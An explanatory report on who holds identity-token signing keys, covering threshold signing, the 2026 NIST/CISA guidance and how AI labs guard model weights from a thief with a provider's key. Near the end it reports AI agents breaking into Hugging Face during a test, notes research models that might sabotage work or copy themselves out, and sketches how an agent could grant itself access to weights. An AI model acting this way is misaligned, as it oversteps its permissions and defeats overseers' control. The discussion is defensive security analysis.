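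Servers that run the same software can share its flaws. Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2023), in *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets*, extracted keys from several systems that used threshold signing to protect cryptocurrency. One attack needed a million signatures, but another needed only one. The systems were designed so that an intruder would have to compromise several parties, but the flaws let the researchers get around that requirement.

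A flaw in the relying party's verification software can let an attacker in without either key. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-4658* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a critical flaw in the OpenPubkey library that could let a specially crafted token bypass signature verification. An attacker could use such a token to get past opkssh without stealing anything. Version 0.10.0 of the library and version 0.5.0 of opkssh fixed the flaw. Debian's stable release still lists opkssh 0.4.0. Debian may have built that package with a corrected library, but an administrator should confirm this before relying on it.

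### Changes, recovery and lockout

A second signature helps only at relying parties that require it, and each of them has to be modified to check it. opkssh is close to the easiest case, because SSH servers already have a setting for an outside checking program. Even so, according to opkssh's release notes, a change to certificates in version 10.13 of OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, broke every earlier version of opkssh. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) left OpenPubkey support to future work, noting that most software for verifying signatures expects certificates and would need modification. Threshold signing requires no changes at relying parties, but the provider has to rebuild its signing service.

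Recovery also takes more work. When Dana loses her hardware key, the cosigner's staff have to confirm who she is before they register another. Emailing her a reset link would be easiest, but a thief with the provider's key may be able to read that email. The staff therefore need another method, such as checking her identity in person, which is slow for a company with offices in many countries.

Requiring two signers also means that either one can stop everybody from signing in. The arithmetic is the same as for theft but with the formulas swapped, because one failure is enough to cause an outage. Suppose, again with invented figures and independent failures, that each server has a 5% chance of compromise in a year and is out of service 0.1% of the time.

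| Servers that must sign | Chance of forgery in a year | Time without sign-in in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 5% | 8.8 hours |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 17.5 hours |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | About 1.6 minutes |

Requiring two of three servers to sign looks like the best compromise, though a company has to run or rent an independent third server. Ferretti and colleagues note that PESTO, another password-based design, cannot complete a sign-in if even one server is down, and that PASTA has no procedure for restoring a compromised server to a safe state.

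Most companies will want an emergency account in case the cosigner fails. If that account needs only the provider's signature, anyone who steals the provider's key can use it at any time, and the company again depends on one key. For servers, a safer choice is an ordinary SSH key that the company keeps offline, with an alert whenever somebody uses it.

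## The NIST and CISA guidance of September 2026 on token signing keys

Customers who can't hold a provider's signing key can still set conditions on how the provider manages it. NIST Interagency Report 8587, which NIST and CISA finished in September 2026, is the fullest official list of such conditions. It leaves the key with the provider and sets rules for where the provider stores it, how many customers may share it, how long the provider may sign with it, and what the provider has to tell customers about it.

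### From one sentence to a full report

In November 2023, five months after the State Department detected Storm-0558 in its email, NIST added IA-13 to its catalog of security controls for federal systems. A control is a short requirement that each organization meets in its own way. IA-13 requires organizations to use identity providers to manage identities and access rights, under a policy they write themselves. Its three enhancements cover protecting keys, verifying tokens and managing tokens. The one on keys is a single sentence that requires organizations to protect keys "from disclosure and misuse" and does not mention hardware or lifetimes.

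According to Wiley Connect's *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*, a presidential order of January 2025 directed NIST to write guidelines on how cloud providers manage access tokens and keys, and another order that June kept the instruction. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), both NIST staff members, published a draft that December, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*. NIST (2026) announced the final version on September 15.

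*CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that nearly 250 public comments shaped the final text. Google, Microsoft, Okta, Amazon and Oracle also contributed through a CISA program. These companies hold the keys, so they know the subject very well but also have an interest in rules that are easy to meet, which is a reason to compare the final version with the draft.

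The draft attributes the 2023 intrusion to a key that was "inadvertently exposed", and Mascellino's account of the final text is similar. Accidental exposure is Microsoft's leading hypothesis, but the Cyber Safety Review Board did not determine the cause.

### Whom the guidance binds

The guidance is for federal agencies and the cloud providers that serve them, and following it is voluntary. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write "MUST" in capitals throughout the draft, but the word applies only to organizations that claim to conform. White House budget office policy, a contract or a grant can make the guidance binding. gHale (2026), in *Protecting Online Identity, Access Tokens*, quotes Galluzzo as recommending the guidance to anyone in government or industry who uses tokens to manage access. Dana's company could therefore copy the rules into its contract with Okta, which has no obligation to the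 company under them until then.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* that the guidance also covers only tokens signed with a private key and checked with a public one. The alternative is for applications to ask a central server about each session. The draft describes this as usually more secure but harder to run at scale, and sets no rules for it. It therefore doesn't require a check against the provider's own records, like the one Google uses to catch forged tokens. Mascellino reports that the final rules apply to tokens used by AI agents, though NIST and CISA are still working on separate guidelines for the wider risks of giving agents access.

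### Who does what

The draft includes an example of how a provider and a customer might divide the work for software delivered as a service.

| Provider | Customer | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security and infrastructure | Access policies and users' permissions | Training users |
| Core identity services | Second factors and sessions | Responding to incidents |
| Issuing and signing tokens | Applications' own secrets | Continuous monitoring |
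| Secret storage and HSMs | Application logs | |
| Infrastructure logs | | |

This is the closest thing to an official US answer on who should hold the signing key, but it is only an example and covers one kind of service. Pogorelec reports that the final text also makes providers responsible for protecting signing keys.

An agency that wanted more control could cite another part of the draft, under which providers should let customers select and adjust security features as far as is practical. A customer-managed signing key, like the one Google offers for Kubernetes clusters, is arguably such a feature. This option does not appear in the draft's rules on protecting keys.

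### How the final rules differ from the draft

US agencies rate each system as low, moderate or high impact, based on the harm a breach or failure would cause. Both versions of the guidance use these ratings, but for different purposes.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final text, as Mascellino reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate-impact systems | Store and use the key in an HSM, in a secure chip in the server or with confidential computing | Hardware-backed or isolated storage; the key never stays permanently on the machines that use it |
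| High-impact systems | HSM required | As above, and sign in an isolated execution environment |
| Longest use of a signing key | 30 days if a provider's customers share it; three months if one customer has its own; one year on an organization's own premises | 90 days for high-impact systems; one year for others |
| Who may share a key | The smallest reasonable group, such as one tenant or a set of customers | The narrowest sensible boundary |
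| Life of an access or identity token | Generally an hour at most | An hour at most |

The draft required an HSM for every high-impact system, but Mascellino mentions no such rule in the final text. An "isolated execution environment" presumably includes confidential computing, so NIST may have dropped the HSM requirement. Dropping it would suit Microsoft, which reportedly stores its keys in HSMs but signs in encrypted memory. Galluzzo and Regenscheid warned in the draft that confidential computing is more exposed to attack than dedicated hardware.

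The change still seems reasonable, since an intruder who controls the sign-in software can get false tokens signed with either. A rule that the largest providers couldn't meet at full scale would probably have led to exemptions.

The storage rule is harder for organizations that run their own servers to meet. By default, AD FS protects its signing key only with software encryption, so an agency with a moderate-impact system would have to attach an HSM or use some other isolated storage.

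Under the draft, providers should also never export a private key unencrypted, and they must keep a list of the people and systems allowed to receive backups. Once they withdraw a key, they must destroy every copy. Microsoft first reported, but then could not confirm, that its key left its signing system in an unencrypted crash dump. These rules are meant to prevent keys from leaving that way.

### How long a key may sign

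A key stolen at a random point in its life has, on average, half its life left. The thief can use it for about 15 days under a 30-day limit, 45 days under a 90-day limit and six months under a one-year limit. The key works for longer against applications that store old verification keys.

The draft gave shared keys the shortest lifetimes because stealing one exposes the most customers. A key for a single customer could last about three times as long, which gave providers a reason to separate their customers. Under the final rule, as Mascellino describes it, the limit depends only on the impact rating. A key shared by many moderate-impact customers could sign for a year, about twelve times as long as in the draft. NIST had asked reviewers about the length and grouping of these periods, so the change probably came from their comments. The draft's approach seems better for limiting the damage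 from a stolen platform key.

| Key | Current practice | Under the draft | Under the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra platform key | Microsoft replaces it every 30 days | Just within the limit | Within both limits |
| Okta tenant key | Okta replaces it about four times a year | About at the three-month limit | Within the one-year limit; about at the 90-day one |
| Google Workspace SAML certificate | Lasts five years unless the customer replaces it | Far over | Far over |
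| Customer-managed key for a Google Kubernetes cluster | Google suggests replacing it only in an emergency or if the customer's rules require it | Over, unless the customer sets a schedule | Over, unless the customer sets a schedule |
| AD FS certificate | US agencies advise replacing it every 12 months | At the limit | At the one-year limit; too long for high-impact systems |

The customer has to act in two of these cases. An agency that uses Google's SAML certificates would have to replace them every year and update each application by hand. An agency with a customer-managed cluster key would have to schedule the key's replacement itself.

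Even a one-year limit would have retired Microsoft's 2016 key by 2017. But the draft covers only federal systems, and the stolen key belonged to Microsoft's consumer system. A provider could follow the lifetime rules for all its government keys and still neglect a consumer key.

### Keeping outside keys out

Mascellino reports that, under the guidance, a key valid outside a federally authorized environment must not sign tokens inside one. In the draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid give the example of a key from a provider's commercial service, which should not work for a government customer. If Microsoft had enforced such a rule in 2023, the stolen key could not have been used to access the State Department's mail.

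Google would seem to have difficulty meeting this rule, because an agency that relied on its ID tokens would be trusting keys that Google uses worldwide, including outside the government. Google may have a separate arrangement for agencies, but its general documentation doesn't describe one. Microsoft's national clouds already have their own signing keys.

Providers can more easily satisfy the rule that they should share keys as narrowly as reasonable. The draft's examples range from a single tenant to "a set of customers", so a provider could use one key for all its federal customers and argue that this was reasonable. Okta, Auth0 and Transmit Security already go further and use separate keys for each tenant.

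A written boundary works only if the relying party enforces it, and in 2023 Exchange Online did not. The draft recommends an immediate alert when a token's audience field is missing or incorrect, but Storm-0558 could have avoided that alert because a forger can write the correct audience. A correctly programmed alert for tokens signed with a key from the wrong system would have detected the attack.

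The draft also advises against granting access based on a valid token alone. For example, a mail service could refuse a token from an unregistered device. This would make a stolen signing key less useful, but only if the mail service checks the device itself instead of relying on device information in the token, which an attacker with the key could forge.

### Documentation and tests

The draft tells each provider to document how long its keys may sign tokens, which customers each key covers and how the provider revokes tokens. It also recommends an inventory that lists each key's purpose, storage location and expected lifetime. If Microsoft had given its customers such an inventory in 2022, including its consumer keys, they could have seen that the 2016 key was past its planned retirement date. The inventory would not have revealed the theft, and Microsoft would have wrongly listed the key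 as working only for personal accounts.

Documentation records what a provider intends or believes. In the security newsletter article *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, Wes (2026) argues that customers should ask for evidence that the protections work. Wes suggests watching a test in which old tokens and retired keys fail, and measuring the time between a revocation command and the last successful access.

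A similar test could have exposed the error in Exchange Online before anyone exploited it. Microsoft could have signed a token for a test business mailbox with a consumer key and presented it to the mail service while a customer watched. Only Microsoft could have run this test, because the test required the signing key. It would not have revealed whether someone had already stolen a key, and someone would first have had to think of trying a consumer key on a business mailbox.

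Customers can test their own part without the provider. Wes describes a CISA exercise that found that two organizations lacked mature procedures for revoking tokens. In one case, the testers used a stolen refresh token to create a new application credential, which kept working after staff had dealt with the affected user.

### Logs

Galluzzo and Regenscheid observe that many real token compromises could be detected only by monitoring account activity and studying the provider's logs. Yet the draft requires only that providers keep tamper-resistant logs of token events and make "information about their log data" available to federal customers. This could mean a description of the logs rather than the logs themselves, so an agency should specify in its contract which logs it will receive.

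The kind of log matters too. In 2023, the mailbox access log revealed the intrusion to those who had it. Microsoft took ten days to discover that the intruders' tokens had never come from its sign-in system. Customers could have discovered this with a log of issued tokens. A log of signatures made with the key would not have recorded the forgeries, because the intruders could sign on their own computers. A log of access to the key might have recorded the theft, unless the key had already leaked to a system where nobody was watching for it.

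The draft also suggests monitoring for tokens that refer to retired keys. After Microsoft withdrew the stolen key, the intruders kept trying to use it, and Microsoft learned from those tokens. This monitoring would not have detected the intruders while the key was still valid.

### Audit reports

An outside auditor can check things that customers can't, such as whether the keys really are in HSMs. In 2022 an auditor could have compared Microsoft's consumer keys with their planned retirement dates and found that staff had stopped replacing them. But an audit for business or government customers would probably have covered only the systems those customers used. It would also have missed the error in Exchange Online unless the auditor tested the token checks. An auditor couldn't have found the theft either, because Microsoft had no records of it.

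The customer also has to act on what it receives, since a right to monitor the provider does little for a customer that doesn't use it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined two cloud systems at each of four federal agencies and made 12 recommendations to three of them, including the State Department. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies had not fully implemented continuous monitoring and incident response.

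Audits could still give the voluntary guidance more force. FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services for agencies, has revised how providers demonstrate their security, according to Executive Gov. If FedRAMP made the signing-key rules a condition of authorization, every provider that wanted federal customers would have to follow them.

### Contract terms

A contract can oblige the provider to disclose what it knows, although it can't uncover a theft by itself. In 2023 a clause on logs could have given the Commerce Department the mailbox records it lacked. A clause on corrections could have required Microsoft to tell customers promptly that it had no evidence for its crash-dump explanation, instead of waiting about four months after it told the Board. A deadline for reporting breaches would have helped less, because such deadlines normally run from when the provider learns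 of the breach, and Microsoft learned of this one from a customer.

A customer could ask for a maximum lifetime for signing keys, its own key or at least one shared only with a named group of customers, specified logs, and a yearly test with keys from the wrong system. It should ask for the lifetime limit to cover every key that its services could accept by mistake, including consumer keys. The contract also needs a remedy, such as the right to leave without penalty, because the provider may otherwise find it cheaper to break its promises.

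A large agency may be able to negotiate such terms, but Dana's company will probably have to accept the provider's standard contract. The company can still benefit if an agency gets a provider to correct a faulty token check, because the provider will usually correct it for everyone who uses the same software. The right to see logs or witness a test, however, belongs only to the customer that negotiated it.

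## Whose keys can open a store of model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model anywhere. After the Storm-0558 intrusion, Microsoft could withdraw the stolen key and shut the intruders out of its customers' mail. An AI lab could likewise shut out an intruder who had downloaded its weights with a forged token, but the intruder would keep the copy. Logs, audits and breach notices mostly help after a theft, so they are less useful to a lab than to most customers. The lab needs to know beforehand whether one stolen key would be enough to get its weights.

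### What labs have published about their identity systems

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes how the company develops its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI built its "identity foundation" on Microsoft's Entra ID, and anyone reading the storage that holds research weights must be authenticated and authorized through Azure. Microsoft's signing keys therefore probably helped protect OpenAI's unreleased models then. OpenAI also connects Entra to its own authentication and authorization systems, and an outsider can't tell whether any of them would stop a forged Microsoft token.

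OpenAI handles access requests through an internal system called AccessManager. Several people have to approve access to storage that contains weights, and the permission expires unless someone renews it. The storage connects to OpenAI's network through private links, which reduces its exposure to the internet, and the network blocks outgoing traffic to any address that isn't on an approved list. OpenAI withholds its detection methods.

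Some of these controls would hinder a thief with Microsoft's signing key more than others. The network rules don't depend on the name in a token, so the thief would still need a route to the storage and a way to get the files out. The approvals only determine who receives permission, and the thief could forge a token naming someone who already has it. OpenAI's staff also use YubiKeys, a brand of hardware security key, according to SecurityBrief. These protect against phishing but, like other second factors, don't stop forged tokens.

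OpenAI called its 2024 account a snapshot, and its later statements are more general. In a 2025 document on its partnerships with other countries, OpenAI promises "hardware-backed security, zero-trust architecture, and strong cryptographic safeguards". A lab could meet that description using either a hosted identity provider or its own. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI was restructuring its research infrastructure to contain its models more strictly, so the 2024 account may no longer describe how its staff sign in.

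OpenAI's choice doesn't indicate which identity provider Anthropic uses or who holds Anthropic's signing keys. Google is both provider and customer, since it develops the Gemini models and runs the cloud and identity platform that it sells to others. If Google guards its weights with its own tokens, no outside vendor can sign a token that opens them, but Google then has to protect both the key and the weights. A stolen Google key might threaten Google's models as well as its customers' data, unless Google uses separate keys for its internal systems.

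### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organization, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Some of RAND's advice on identity, keys and vendors |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Single sign-on, a standard identity provider and a second factor |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who take easy opportunities | Hardware security keys; encryption keys in a key management system; a security review of every vendor |
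| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the lab's own insiders | No third-party service with access to the weights; suppliers as secure as the lab; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Encryption key for the weights created and kept inside protected hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on an isolated network or in specialized HSMs; no way to recover a lost key; eight independent layers |

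RAND offers these levels as benchmarks, not a complete standard. The experts it consulted largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

RAND thinks most organizations at SL1 and SL2 should use existing identity products unmodified, because a home-made system is more likely to add flaws than remove them. From SL3 upward, it recommends more investment in proprietary systems, on top of established ones. This fits the record of self-hosted servers, which protect keys well only if skilled people maintain them.

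RAND also treats identity vendors as a possible route for attackers. It lists Storm-0558 and the 2022 Okta breach, which came through one of Okta's own vendors, as supply chain attacks. It separately describes attackers who compromise a "credentials authority" and can then create false credentials that give them much more access than they started with. Stealing a platform's signing key is an example of this kind of compromise.

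The SL3 rule against third-party access is hard to apply to an identity provider. RAND still lets a lab use cloud storage at this level, on a network dedicated to sensitive data, so the rule can't exclude every company that handles the files. An identity provider that can sign a token for the storage could also reach the files, and RAND doesn't say whether this counts as access. The rule on suppliers is clearer. If a supplier's employees, code or services could reach the weights, the lab has to confirm that the supplier is as secure as the lab itself. A lab would struggle to confirm this for signing keys it cannot inspect.

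RAND's requirement for independent layers is more useful. Each layer must hold even if all the others fail completely. A lab might count its sign-in page, approval tool and storage permissions as three layers. If all three accept tokens signed with the same platform key, a thief with that key can get past all of them, so they count as only one layer under RAND's requirement. The lab then needs another protection that doesn't depend on that key before it can claim SL3.

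In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues turned the top level, SL5, into draft requirements. They belong to a nonprofit task force that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this does not mean they endorse the draft or that their employers follow it.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Its section on identification is about AI chips, which must prove their identity to each other with keys built into the hardware. It has no rules on how staff sign in or which identity vendors a lab may use. But Thiergart and colleagues forbid any connection between the lab's most secure network and outside networks, and a hosted identity platform can't sign anyone in to a network it can't reach. A lab that followed the draft would therefore have to run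 an identity system inside that network. The weights would sit in even more isolated "weight enclaves" within the network.

The draft also emphasizes having two people approve sensitive operations on the weights or on the cryptographic keys that protect them. At least one person involved in an operation on the weights must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. For connections between sites, the lab must encrypt traffic twice, using devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The same reasoning applies to a second signature on a token, where the benefit depends on the two keys failing independently.

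A well-guarded weight store doesn't protect the rest of a lab's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to the techniques behind the models and identifies 44 ways to steal them. These techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a brief conversation can give some of them away. Storm-0558 used its stolen key to read email, so a lab that moves only its weights out of a provider's reach may still lose a good deal of know-how to a thief with the provider's key.

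### One stolen key at a hypothetical lab

Suppose an AI lab keeps its model weights as files in a provider's cloud storage. A managed Kubernetes cluster in the same cloud loads them to run the model, and staff sign in through the same provider's identity platform. The storage service encrypts the files on disk, but it decrypts them for any request with a valid token for an account with permission.

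An intruder who steals the provider's platform key could sign a token in Dana's name, but Dana's permission to read the weights may have expired. The cluster's cloud identity is more useful to the intruder. The cluster has to load the weights whenever a machine restarts, so it always has permission, and nobody approves each download. The intruder can sign a token for that identity and request the files from the storage service.

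If the storage accepts requests only from the lab's private network, the intruder needs another step. A forged token for a cloud administrator might be enough, because an administrator can start a machine inside that network or change that restriction. The table covers the case where the intruder can do this and the provider's services don't check tokens against records of those the provider issued. Google does this check where it can, and Microsoft has begun to do it.

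| Arrangement | Is one stolen provider key enough to read the weights? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The provider holds all the signing keys | Yes | The storage service accepts the forged token |
| The lab runs its own identity server and federates it with the cloud | Yes | The storage service still checks the provider's signature, and the lab's key is now another way in |
| The lab manages the cluster's signing key | Yes | The intruder goes straight to storage and doesn't need a cluster token |
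| Only the lab's internal tools require a second signature | Yes | The storage service doesn't check the second signature |
| A server run by the lab requires a second signature before it decrypts the weights | No | The intruder also needs the second signer's key |
| The weights are on the lab's machines, and staff sign in through the hosted provider | Yes, if the provider's token is all the machines require | The intruder signs in as someone with access |
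| The weights are on the lab's machines, and nothing there accepts the provider's tokens | No | The provider's key is useless there |

A customer-managed cluster key still gives the lab a log of signatures to check, but it doesn't protect the weights, because the storage service accepts only cloud tokens.

A second signature helps only if every route to the readable weights requires it. In the fifth row, the storage holds files that the provider can't decrypt, and the lab's server has the decryption key. Like an OpenPubkey cosigner, that server must be inaccessible to anyone who has only the provider's tokens.

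If staff still sign in through the hosted provider, moving the weights to the lab's own building could make a forged token more useful to an attacker, because the lab's machines can't check tokens against the provider's records. The lab could require a hardware key that it registered itself, which would stop someone who had only the provider's signing key.

The lab also has to find every copy of the weights. A backup in cloud storage would put the lab back in the first row of the table, and an intruder who finds a copy on a laptop doesn't need a signing key. RAND warns that forgotten training files and researchers' temporary copies can be less secure than the main store, and it calls for all copies to be kept on servers from SL2 up. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, Thiergart said that labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

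### Keeping the decryption key outside the cloud

A lab can store weights in the cloud without letting the provider read them by encrypting the files before upload and keeping the decryption key on its own equipment. An intruder who forges a storage token then gets only the encrypted files. However, the lab's cloud machines need the key to run the model, so the lab has to decide when its key server should release the key.

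In one version of external key management, the provider's storage service does the encryption and calls the lab's key server to unlock a file each time somebody requests it. This doesn't stop an intruder with a forged token, because the storage service accepts the token and sends the key server a normal request for the weights, which the key server approves. The lab does get its own log of the request and can cut off access without waiting for the provider.

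With attested key release, the key server sends the key only to a machine that has proved what hardware and software it is running. A release could go like this:

1. A machine in the cloud starts up. Its processor computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads.
2. Inside a protected area of memory, the machine generates a temporary key pair.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the software's fingerprint, the temporary public key and a random number from the lab's key server. It signs with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
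4. The key server checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. It confirms that the random number is the one it sent and that the fingerprint is on the lab's list of approved software.
5. The key server encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the protected area of that machine can read it.
6. The machine downloads the encrypted weights and decrypts them inside the protected area.

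The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old report. The temporary key ties the release to one machine, much as OpenPubkey ties a token to a key on Dana's device. If the lab's server does all the checks itself, the release involves no provider-signed token. An intruder with the platform key can start a machine in the lab's cloud account, but the key server will reject the machine unless it runs approved software on genuine hardware.

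The protection depends on who does the checking in step 4.

| What the key server accepts as proof | What a thief with the provider's platform key can do |
|---|---|
| A request from the provider's storage service | Get the weights by sending the storage service a forged token |
| A provider-signed token that names an approved program | Forge the token and get the decryption key |
| A statement from the provider's attestation service that the machine passed | Nothing directly, if that service signs with a separate key |
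| The chip's own report, which the lab checks | Nothing directly |

In the third row, the provider examines the chip's report and signs a new token with the result. This saves the lab from interpreting reports from several kinds of chip, but the release again depends on the provider's signature. The provider, or anyone who stole the attestation service's key, could forge a passing result for any machine. Labs that want protection from the provider should check the chip's report themselves.

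Staff who can change the list of approved software can also release the key that decrypts the weights. If they sign in to the key server through the hosted provider, a thief with the platform's token-signing key can pose as one of them and approve a program that copies the weights. The key server would then release the decryption key to that program because it is on the list. The same could happen if the lab's build system automatically adds new software to the list and accepts the provider's tokens. The lab can prevent this by requiring two people to approve each change with hardware keys that the lab registered itself.

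At SL4, RAND recommends a stricter design in which the protected hardware creates the encryption key and never releases it, so a thief can't trick a key server into sending it. This is less flexible, because the lab can't send the same key to another thousand machines when demand rises. At SL5, RAND also rules out any way to recover a lost key, which removes emergency access that an intruder might exploit. The lab would then need copies of the model under other keys, or it could lose the model to a hardware failure.

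If a lab uses an outside key server and that server fails, machines already running can continue, but new ones can't load the model. The lab will want a spare, which it has to protect just as carefully.

### What remains exposed while the model runs

A machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. Thiergart and colleagues note that this makes the computing cores an attractive target, and they want chips that resist tampering wherever the data is readable. Current AI chips don't meet their requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected part of the main processor to isolate memory and check code, and commercial products generally don't claim to withstand physical attacks. A cloud provider has physical access to its machines, so attestation doesn't fully protect the weights from the provider.

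In 2024, OpenAI called for better trusted computing for AI chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* lists this first among the company's six proposed measures.

Attestation shows that the machine is running software from the approved list, but not that the software is safe. If the list includes a debugging tool that can save the weights to a file, anyone who controls the tool can take them. According to RAND, many existing research tools have this kind of full access. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive programming inside the weight enclaves and require the lab to test and sign all code first. They also warn that an attacker could combine several harmless operations into one that leaks the weights.

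Limits on outgoing data can protect the weights even from an intruder with a perfect forged token, if the limits don't depend on identity. As one option for SL3, RAND suggests letting up to 50 approved researchers each take 1 gigabyte of output a month from a machine that holds the weights. RAND says some models had already reached 1 terabyte in 2024. At that size, one researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to copy the weights.

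An intruder with the signing key could pose as all 50 researchers and use all their quotas at once. Copying the weights would then take 20 months instead of 83 years. Copies with 4 bits per weight still work fairly well, so if the lab stores 16 bits per weight, the intruder could take a usable copy a quarter of the size in five months. A lab should notice five months of constant downloads by all its researchers.

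At SL4, RAND recommends limiting the total data that can leave through hardware, such as cables with limited capacity. If no more than 5% of the weights' size can leave in a year, a full copy takes at least 20 years and the quarter-size copy at least five, no matter how many people the intruder can impersonate. Experts disagreed about whether labs could impose such limits without disrupting legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues also rely on a physical limit and admit that it works only if the weights are much larger than the output the lab needs.

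An intruder can also imitate a model without copying its weights, by training another model on enough of its answers. Labs limit how much each customer may ask, but RAND notes that an intruder with an employee's credentials could reset those limits. A forged token for an employee who can change them would work just as well. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent this, because the model still has to answer questions.

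### The vendor compared with the lab's own people and agents

A lab that takes a signing or decryption key away from a vendor reduces the risks that the vendor will lose the key, as Microsoft did, that a vendor employee will misuse it, and that a government will order the vendor to use it, perhaps in secret. RAND mentions that governments can compel suppliers by law or make secret agreements with them.

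For legal orders, the decryption key matters more than the signing key. If the provider stores readable weights, it can comply with an order without forging a token. If the lab encrypts the weights and checks attestation itself, the provider can hand over only encrypted files, unless it attacks the running machines. The government then has to approach the lab, which learns of the order and can challenge it in court. This benefits a lab that uses a foreign provider. A lab in the same country as its provider gains less, because the same government can order the lab to hand over the weights.

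RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger, and the lab's own staff are closer to a key the lab holds. RAND estimates that a capable criminal group has a 60–80% chance of success against a given target through bribery or persuasion, and that the most capable states have a chance above 80%. Its figures for extortion are the same. These are rough averages of expert opinion and describe the most capable attackers in each category, but they make it hard to argue that a key is safe merely because it is in the lab's building.

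RAND suggests that at SL3 no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. If a lab follows this advice but ten other people run its identity server, and any of them can have it sign a token for any of the 20, then 30 people can copy the weights. With a hosted provider, the extra people are the vendor's employees who can use its signing service, and the lab can't count them. RAND is also particularly worried about "break glass" access, which lets certain staff bypass the normal controls in an emergency or for legal reasons. A lab that takes over its own keys usually has to create such access itself.

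Outside intruders can also obtain a signing key that the lab holds, as they did with other customers' keys in the SolarWinds campaign. A lab that sets up an ordinary AD FS server to avoid relying on Microsoft's key would give intruders another key to target.

AI agents are a newer kind of insider. Thiergart and colleagues expect that models doing research inside a lab may try to sabotage the work or copy themselves out. Many defenses against spies also help against this danger, but the draft has no measures specific to it yet. In a real case in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model.

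One advantage of a vendor-held signing key is that an agent inside the lab can't find a copy of it on the lab's machines. But an agent that helps write the lab's infrastructure code may not need the key, because it could add a trusted issuer, give its own account permission to read the weights, or put a program on the key server's approved list. In 2024, OpenAI used GPT-4 in AccessManager to suggest which permissions staff should request, and people reviewed the suggestions. OpenAI also required more than one person to approve changes to infrastructure code before deployment. That rule protects against an agent only if the reviewers understand the change and the agent can't approve it in their names.

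For a lab that uses the cloud, holding the decryption key therefore seems more worthwhile than holding the sign-in key. The storage service will accept the provider's tokens either way, but a thief with those tokens can't read files that only the lab can decrypt. The lab should keep the decryption key in a hardware security module (HSM), check each machine's attestation itself, and require two people to approve any change to the rules for releasing the key. Both people should give their approval from computers on which no agent can run.
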